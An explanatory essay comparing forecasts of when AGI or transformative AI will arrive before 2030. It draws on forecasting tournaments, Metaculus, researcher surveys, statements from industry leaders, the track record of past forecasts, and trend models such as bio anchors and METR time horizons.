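The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other good forecasters' answers.

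The tournament's best-known figures for AGI by 2030 are 1% from superforecasters, 3% from all experts and 9% from AI experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) specifies that the event being forecast is the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. AGI could exist without Bostrom affirming it, and he could affirm it too early. The 9% is the median of only five people's forecasts. For 2050, the same three groups gave 20.5%, 45.5% and 46%.

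Another question in the tournament used concrete tests. It asked when a single AI system would be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it
- answer questions competently across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

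The median dates were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. Both groups also gave a range with a 90% chance of containing the true date, leaving 5% for earlier dates and 5% for later ones. The experts' range began in 2029, so they gave the system about a 5% chance of arriving by then. The superforecasters' range began in 2035, so they gave it less than a 5% chance of arriving before 2030.

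After the tournament, the institute asked participants explicitly about transformative AI, which it defined as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The median superforecaster gave that a 3.8% chance by 2070, and the median AI expert gave it 15%. The superforecasters' median probability of such growth before 2030 can therefore be at most 3.8%.

There is some reason to doubt the exact figure, because the superforecasters' answers to related questions seem inconsistent. They gave a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100, although the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, just after giving a chance of about 21% that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050. Of the superforecasters, 26% gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but 38% agreed with the statement that AGI will arise within the next 50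 years. Hadshar notes that direct questions about AGI produced later dates than indirect ones.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in public competitions, has been less skeptical. In 2022, eleven of its members gave a combined 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, with individual answers from 10% to 70%. Their definition of AGI was close to transformative AI, since it required systems to cause a change as profound as cheap AI that fully replaces human labor would cause. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 the group gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030.

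Samotsvety's 2023 timeline was twelve years shorter than the one it gave a few months before, but the two are not directly comparable. The 2023 estimate was for a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. A system could pass that test without changing the economy at all. Some of the difference may still be a real change of mind, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts.

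Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI, one on *weakly general* AI and one on the *first general AI system*. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a limited Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To count as the first general AI system, it must pass a longer and harder Turing test, score highly on questions from many fields and on programming problems, and be able to direct a robot that assembles a model car. According to Hadshar, the tournament's four tests are harder than Metaculus's tests for weakly general AI and easier than its tests for the first general AI system.

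In October 2022, the median dates on Metaculus were 2028 for the weaker question, on weakly general AI, and 2040 for the stronger one, on the first general AI system. In the site's question list of 26 July 2026, the weaker question's median had hardly changed, at August 2028, but the stronger one's had moved about eight years earlier, to October 2032. So the Metaculus community gave weakly general AI more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, and the first general AI system less than 50%.

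### What individuals have said

The heads of AI companies usually name a date without a probability. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in May 2026 that he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030, according to NDTV. Only the first of those years is before 2030. In February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that superintelligence could be two years away. NDTV presents this as a forecast of AGI by 2028, although superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans.

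Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come within two years. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who has left the company, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away.

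On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. By this he means an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. His probability for 2030 must therefore be at least 65%. The word "minimal" may explain much of the difference between his date and that of his colleague Hassabis. Hassabis could consistently think that an AI with typical human abilities will arrive in 2027 and that one matching people at virtually everything will take until 2030.

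Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, forecast a much larger change. In 2022, he guessed a 15% chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, comparing it to an economy that doubles in size every year or two. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He gave no number for this risk, and losing control of AI is a different event from a singularity, so the statement doesn't show that he has raised his 2022 estimate.

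Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, is unusual in forecasting the technology and its use separately. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A straight line between the first two points gives about 32% by the end of 2029. He also gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than 3 years after AGI arrives, and a 50% chance that this will take less than 10 years.

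On his numbers, a changed society before 2030 may be much less likely than AGI. If AGI by his definition has not arrived by the end of December 2026, any later arrival leaves less than three years before 2030. For AI to be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs before 2030, AGI has to arrive in time (32%) and AI has to reach that share of jobs less than three years later (25%). If that delay does not depend on when AGI arrives, the chance of both is at most 32% × 25%, or 8%. It would be higher if an early arrival also made fast adoption more likely.

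### Interests and selection

Company heads profit if investors, customers and new employees believe that AGI is close, so they have a reason to name early dates whether or not they believe them. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He called this "not a marketing stunt" and said that many executives tone down their language in public.

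Coxon was writing about the danger of AI, but few people could believe in that danger without also expecting extremely capable systems fairly soon. His testimony is decent evidence that the early dates are sincere. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and once there, they mostly talk to colleagues who made the same choice. In a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, encouraged people to be suspicious because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that the sample is not representative.

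Employees of AI companies have an advantage in forecasting because they see unreleased models months before anyone else. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts comes from this knowledge. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do, and that the panel expects generative AI to assist with only 18% of American working hours in 2030.

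Academic surveys have a different problem, low response rates. Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 15% took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, and a commenter objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues add that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field.

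Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that low response rates are normal for surveys this large. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, AI Impacts paid respondents, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave a median 5% risk of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

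This is a good reply to the complaint about risk, but most of it does not address dates. People who rarely think about AI's dangers could still expect it to arrive unusually early or late. The one comparison about dates suggests that the survey's dates are too late. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others. The 2024 survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these people share their employers' expectations, having too few of them would also make the combined date later.

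Superforecasters have no obvious financial interest in AGI, but their records mostly come from geopolitical and economic questions with short deadlines. Hadshar notes little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. Samotsvety has more links than most forecasting groups to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining Samotsvety gave 26% for AGI within 20 years, compared with 32% for the whole group. This suggests that involvement in the movement raises forecasts modestly, though five people are too few to measure the effect. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and can forecast hundreds without studying any closely.

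### The estimates together

The table gives each group's or person's probability by the end of 2029, or "by 2030" where that was the deadline. Entries marked "at least", "at most", "above" or "below" are limits inferred from a figure for another date.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence, if science continues undisturbed | About 15% by end of 2029 (median 2047) |
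| Same survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | Below 10% by end of 2029 (median 2116) |
| 1,580 AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence, if science continues undisturbed | About 17% by end of 2029, if the curve kept its 2023 shape (median 2042) |
| 103 AI researchers, Cybernews | October 2026 | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | No probability; 47% to 66% of respondents place it before 2030 |
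| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | At most 20% by end of 2029 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030 |
| Tournament experts, all fields | October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 3% by 2030 |
| Tournament AI experts (five people) | October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 9% by 2030 |
| Tournament experts, all fields | October 2022 | One system passes four tests | About 5% by 2029 (median 2046) |
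| Tournament superforecasters | November 2022 to February 2023 | World economy more than 15% above any earlier year | At most 3.8% by 2030 |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | AGI that transforms the economy or society | At most 32% by 2030 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 31% by 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Above 50% by end of 2029 (median August 2028) |
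| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Below 50% by end of 2029 (median October 2032) |
| Paul Christiano | 2022 | Singularity | 15% by 2030 |
| Scott Alexander | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | About 32% by end of 2029 (median 2034) |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | At least 65% by end of 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | No probability; "2029 or 2030" |
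| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | No probability; "2026 or 2027" |

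## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Probabilities for 2030 differ widely, so it would help to know whose earlier forecasts came true. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's measured abilities would improve, superforecasters more than AI experts. Company leaders have tended to be too optimistic. This is some reason to distrust the very lowest estimates for 2030, but it does not show which of the others to believe.

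### Benchmarks and revenue

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also graded the forecasts he made as a LEAP panelist, and both of his clear misses underestimated progress.

The table covers two benchmarks, FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) and the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems). It also covers the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

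| Measure | Forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Most panelists: below 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% by end of 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% or 53% around end of 2025 (sources differ) |
| 80% time horizon | By end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
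| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast scores of 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and a time horizon of six hours, for the end of 2026. Only the time-horizon forecast still looks about right.

Some of these misses are less dramatic than they look. The experts' LiveCodeBench figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which describes a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected five years later. But according to a comment below the institute's post, this was 5 problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only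 two to the total that AI systems had already solved.

The time-horizon forecasts relied on outdated data. The Forecasting Research Institute collected them in the same spring 2026 survey as its AGI dates, when the baseline was 1.5 hours. If Todd is right that a model reached three hours in April, the panel's December forecast roughly matched what AI could already do.

Forecasts from 2022 show the same tendency over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's review of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that were later achieved.

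| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest did much better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the site asked 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media account, to forecast scores for the end of that year. According to Epoch AI's review of their answers, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems where 1 is the level of a human expert, they forecast 1.1 and the best model scored 1.13. Their forecasts were too low for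 computer use (60%, against an actual 72.6%) and cybersecurity competition tasks (62% against 82%).

Forecasters were too high on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since it thought only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. A later OpenAI audit, cited by Landgrebe and Smith, suggests a higher share, since it found flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that failed all of those would score at most 84%, so the forecasters' error may have come more from misjudging the test than from overestimating the models.

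Half of these 421 people expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so the survey is a direct test of whether people who expect it that early understand AI progress better. Those who expected it before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Even this enthusiastic group underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but applying the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed to the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

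### The miss in mathematics

AI Impacts' December 2024 survey asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. He had given a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

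Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that by May 2026 an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed a much bigger result, a proof by an internal system that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. In October, OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

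OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is strong evidence that the steps are valid, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. Todd wrote in late October that nobody had formally validated the result and that doing so could take years.

There is also a dispute about how much of the work was the system's own. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumors of a breakthrough. It told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data, but he says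 it did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on their drafts.

Mathematicians checked a later result faster. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct on 21 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT published checks of his own. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it cannot award a prize for this proof before late 2028.

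Whether a forecast has come true therefore depends on its resolution criterion. The Riemann proof meets the criterion for LEAP's question, which allows for substantial help, and came about 14 years before the date the panel forecast. It does not meet the criteria for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge chose the general approach himself, and no journal has published the proof. In June 2026, the median forecast on that question, from 17 people, was December 2035.

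The size of the miss is also hard to read from a median or a single date. If LEAP's 60% by 2040 came from a constant hazard rate over 15 years, the probability for 2026 alone would be

1 − 0.4^(1/15) = 5.9%.

A single event that happens despite a 6% forecast does not discredit the forecaster. The result is more worrying alongside the benchmark forecasts, because almost all of those forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

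### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since graded it against events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the scenario. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then speed up AI research so much that AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The group considered this the single most likely course, but its members' median dates were later.

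The grade is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. In February 2026, the group estimated this ratio at about two-thirds, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at roughly 65%, and Todd cites a later update for a range of 70 to 90%. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 51 months, until about July 2029, and at 90% it would take 37 months, until about May 2028. These dates assume a constant ratio, which is doubtful because the scenario's largest acceleration happens in 2027.

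The scenario was too cautious in some respects. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. METR, the research organization that measures time horizons, reported on 5 November that Anthropic's AI development was going about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Members of the group, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, say that if METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario.

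That condition may not hold. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The estimate also concerns scores on well-specified tests, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on the messier tasks of real research. He says the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete at 80% reliability inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* would predict.

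The group's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Eleven months later, after METR's report, Eli Lifland moved his median for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but changes of several years within one year suggest that any single date from the group should have wide error bars.

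### Forecasts that were too fast

Elon Musk has the worst record of the company leaders mentioned so far. The five-year forecast he made in 2020 failed. In 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any human within two years, and those two years have now passed. Even the AI Futures Project gives only a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Dario Amodei's predictions are harder to grade. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer, which puts the deadline at January 2027. The head of Anthropic's programming tool said the same month that AI already wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but engineers also decide what to build and whether it works. Amodei also predicted earlier that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost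 all things by 2026 or 2027, and that deadline is another year away.

Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. That can triple a forecast's length, so Musk's five years from 2020 could extend to 2035. Applied to Amodei's outer date of December 2027, the rule gives a range from that month to late 2033, which doesn't settle whether his forecast would come true before 2030.

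Some optimistic forecasts did not deserve the ridicule they received. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters have underestimated AI's effects on daily life less often. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This does not favor late timelines, because someone who expects a transformation in 2029 can also expect an ordinary economy in 2026.

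### Whom to believe about 2030

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, which could seem decisive. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts out trusting both groups equally should multiply the odds in favor of the experts by the experts' probability for each result divided by the superforecasters'. These ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Their product is about 65, which would raise her trust in the experts from 50% to 98%.

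But multiplying the ratios treats the four results as independent, and they probably share a cause. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which raised all four scores. If the results amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only between two and four, and her trust should rise to between 67% and 80%. Todd cites a similar shared cause as a big reason for his own early misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He also did not fully appreciate that when scores grow by doubling, a rise from 10% to 20% takes no longer than one from 2% to 4%.

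The experts' lead also disappears outside AI. Experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect fast technological change, and AI happened to change fast.

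Timing also biases a scorecard like Todd's, because a review made before the forecasts' deadlines will find too many underestimates. Progress can exceed a forecast for the end of 2026, or for 2030, at any time before the deadline, but a forecast that was too optimistic can be counted as wrong only once the deadline passes. For example, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October.

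Even perfectly accurate forecasts of benchmark scores would not settle when AI will transform society. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how well benchmark scores indicate progress toward human-level AI, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still differ widely on whether transformative AI is likely before 2030.

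No long-range forecast of AGI for 2030 has resolved yet. The tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom affirms AGI stays open until 2030. The institute checked whether forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions correlated with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. That comparison concerned risks rather than arrival dates, but it gives no reason to expect that short-range scores can identify the right long-range forecasters.

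Individual participants and the median of their forecasts also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The algorithm had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly and steadily.

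## What do models built from past trends imply for 2030?

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat an algorithm that simply extended current trends, so it makes sense to ask what such extensions imply for AGI. Since AGI has never been built, modelers have no past arrivals to extrapolate from and extend other trends instead, such as the years that have passed without AGI, the computing power used to train AI, or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Their estimates of the probability of AGI before 2030 range from about 1% to more than 50%, and each depends heavily on one or two numbers that are very hard to measure.

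### Years without AGI

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual starting date for AI research. Each year she hears only how much time, labor and computing power people have put into the field, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability she should give to AGI by some later date. He defined AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

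The simplest estimate uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, with every possible value equally likely at the start. After *n* years without AGI, the probability that it arrives in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The 64 years from 1956 to 2019 therefore give 1/66 for the following year, and about 20% for AGI by 2036. But the rule also gives a probability of 1/2 for the first year, when *n* is zero. Nobody in 1956 had good reason to think that AGI was that likely to arrive within a year, and this starting point inflates all the later estimates.

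Davidson replaced the rule with a family of similar ones that have four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The *number of virtual successes* controls how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The *start date* is when the trials begin.
- The *trial definition* says what counts as one trial, such as a calendar year.

He called the results semi-informative priors, a prior being a probability that someone holds before looking at more specific evidence. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*X*, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*). The chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is

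*k* / (*X* + *n* + *k* − 1).

One of Davidson's central cases has a first-trial probability of 1/300. By the end of 2020, 65 calendar years had passed without AGI, and 16 were left until the end of 2036. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/(300 + 65 + 16 − 1), which is 16/380, or about 4%.

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 71 failures, with three trials left before 2030. The same formula then gives a 3/373, or 0.8%, probability of AGI before 2030. Even Laplace's rule, with its inflated starting point, gives only 4%.

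A trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. The table shows Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036 for each definition of a trial. The low, central and high columns correspond to first-trial probabilities of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 when a trial is a calendar year.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
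|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate doubles if trials are measured in researcher-years and almost quadruples if they are measured in computing power. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so the same 16 years would contain many more trials. If the same multipliers held for the three years before 2030, the 0.8% would become about 1.6% with researcher-years or 3% with computing power. His overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He based it on initial weights, set by intuition, of 30% for each of the three definitions of a trial and 10% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built.

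The first-trial probability is the weakest input, as Davidson acknowledges. He based it on comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and it is debatable which cases are comparable. Decades of failure do little to correct a bad choice. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, 65 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/365. So in this framework, anyone who in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must also have thought that a person in 1956 should expect AGI to take centuries.

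A figure of 1% to 3% for 2030 is low partly because Davidson's model leaves out what AI can now do, such as write software or prove theorems. Davidson meant his result as a starting point to be adjusted for such evidence, and most of the argument about 2030 is over how large the adjustment should be.

### Computing power

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, published a more detailed model in 2020. She compared the computation needed to train a transformative AI model with the computation that developers would be able to buy. Her method had four steps:

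1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra based several estimates on biology, including one on the human brain and one on all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and gave each a weight. These were her biological anchors.
2. Reduce the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Project how much computation the largest training run could use each year, as hardware gets cheaper and companies spend more.
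4. For each year, add up the weights of the estimates that the largest run could cover.

The resulting curve reached about 8% in 2030 and 17% in 2036. It measures the probability that somebody can afford a large enough training run, which differs from the probability that transformative AI exists. A company that could afford the run might lack the data or skill to make it work, or might choose not to try. Transformative AI could also arrive earlier by a cheaper route. Cotra's own probability for AGI before 2036 was 15%, and she put little of it in the first few years after her report. In 2022 she moved her median from around 2050 to 2040.

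*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the website Astral Codex Ten, explains what Ajeya Cotra got wrong. Her projections for spending and hardware prices were close, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, *effective compute*, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had expected. A trillionfold increase takes less than 12 years at the actual rate, compared with about 22 at the rate she expected.

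The 30% came mainly from one study of six programs that classify images. The computation needed to match the best program of 2012 had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a well-defined test, but not for a transformative task that no model can do yet. Later research found that measured progress is about ten times faster on some tasks than on others, and slowest on easy ones, which by 2019 included matching a program from 2012. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

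In 2023, Davidson published an update of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median of 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. If 2030 is a median, the probability by the end of 2029 is a little under 50%, about six times the probability from Cotra's curve.

The corrected figure is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much computation AGI needs. According to the essay, this matters less than it seems, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. A model with only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that has to handle tasks lasting hours or days, gives almost the same dates. This shows that Cotra's stranger anchors did little to distort the forecast. But the remaining anchor could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, an error that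 large would shift the dates by about three years, which is all the time left before 2030.

Other critics noticed the fragility early. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of distributions for important inputs, which made her model overconfident. According to the essay, wider uncertainty might indeed have given early dates more than the 10% or less they got. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such AI has appeared so far. Since 2020, AI has improved mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed.

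### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons measure what AI can do, so they avoid guesses about the brain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

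*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, because a task with *t* = *h* gives *p* = 1/2.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, not how long it can work, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

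*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noted that growth may have been faster since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, points out that the evidence for this initially came from only six models. Later models also fit the faster trend, and most of the recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

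METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". From the end of that month to the end of 2029 is 45 months. If horizons double every *d* months, the horizon at the end of 2029 will be 16 × 2^(45/*d*) hours:

- Doubling every four months gives 11.25 doublings and about 39,000 hours, or more than 19 working years of 2,000 hours each.
- Doubling every seven months gives 6.4 doublings and about 1,400 hours, or a little over eight working months.

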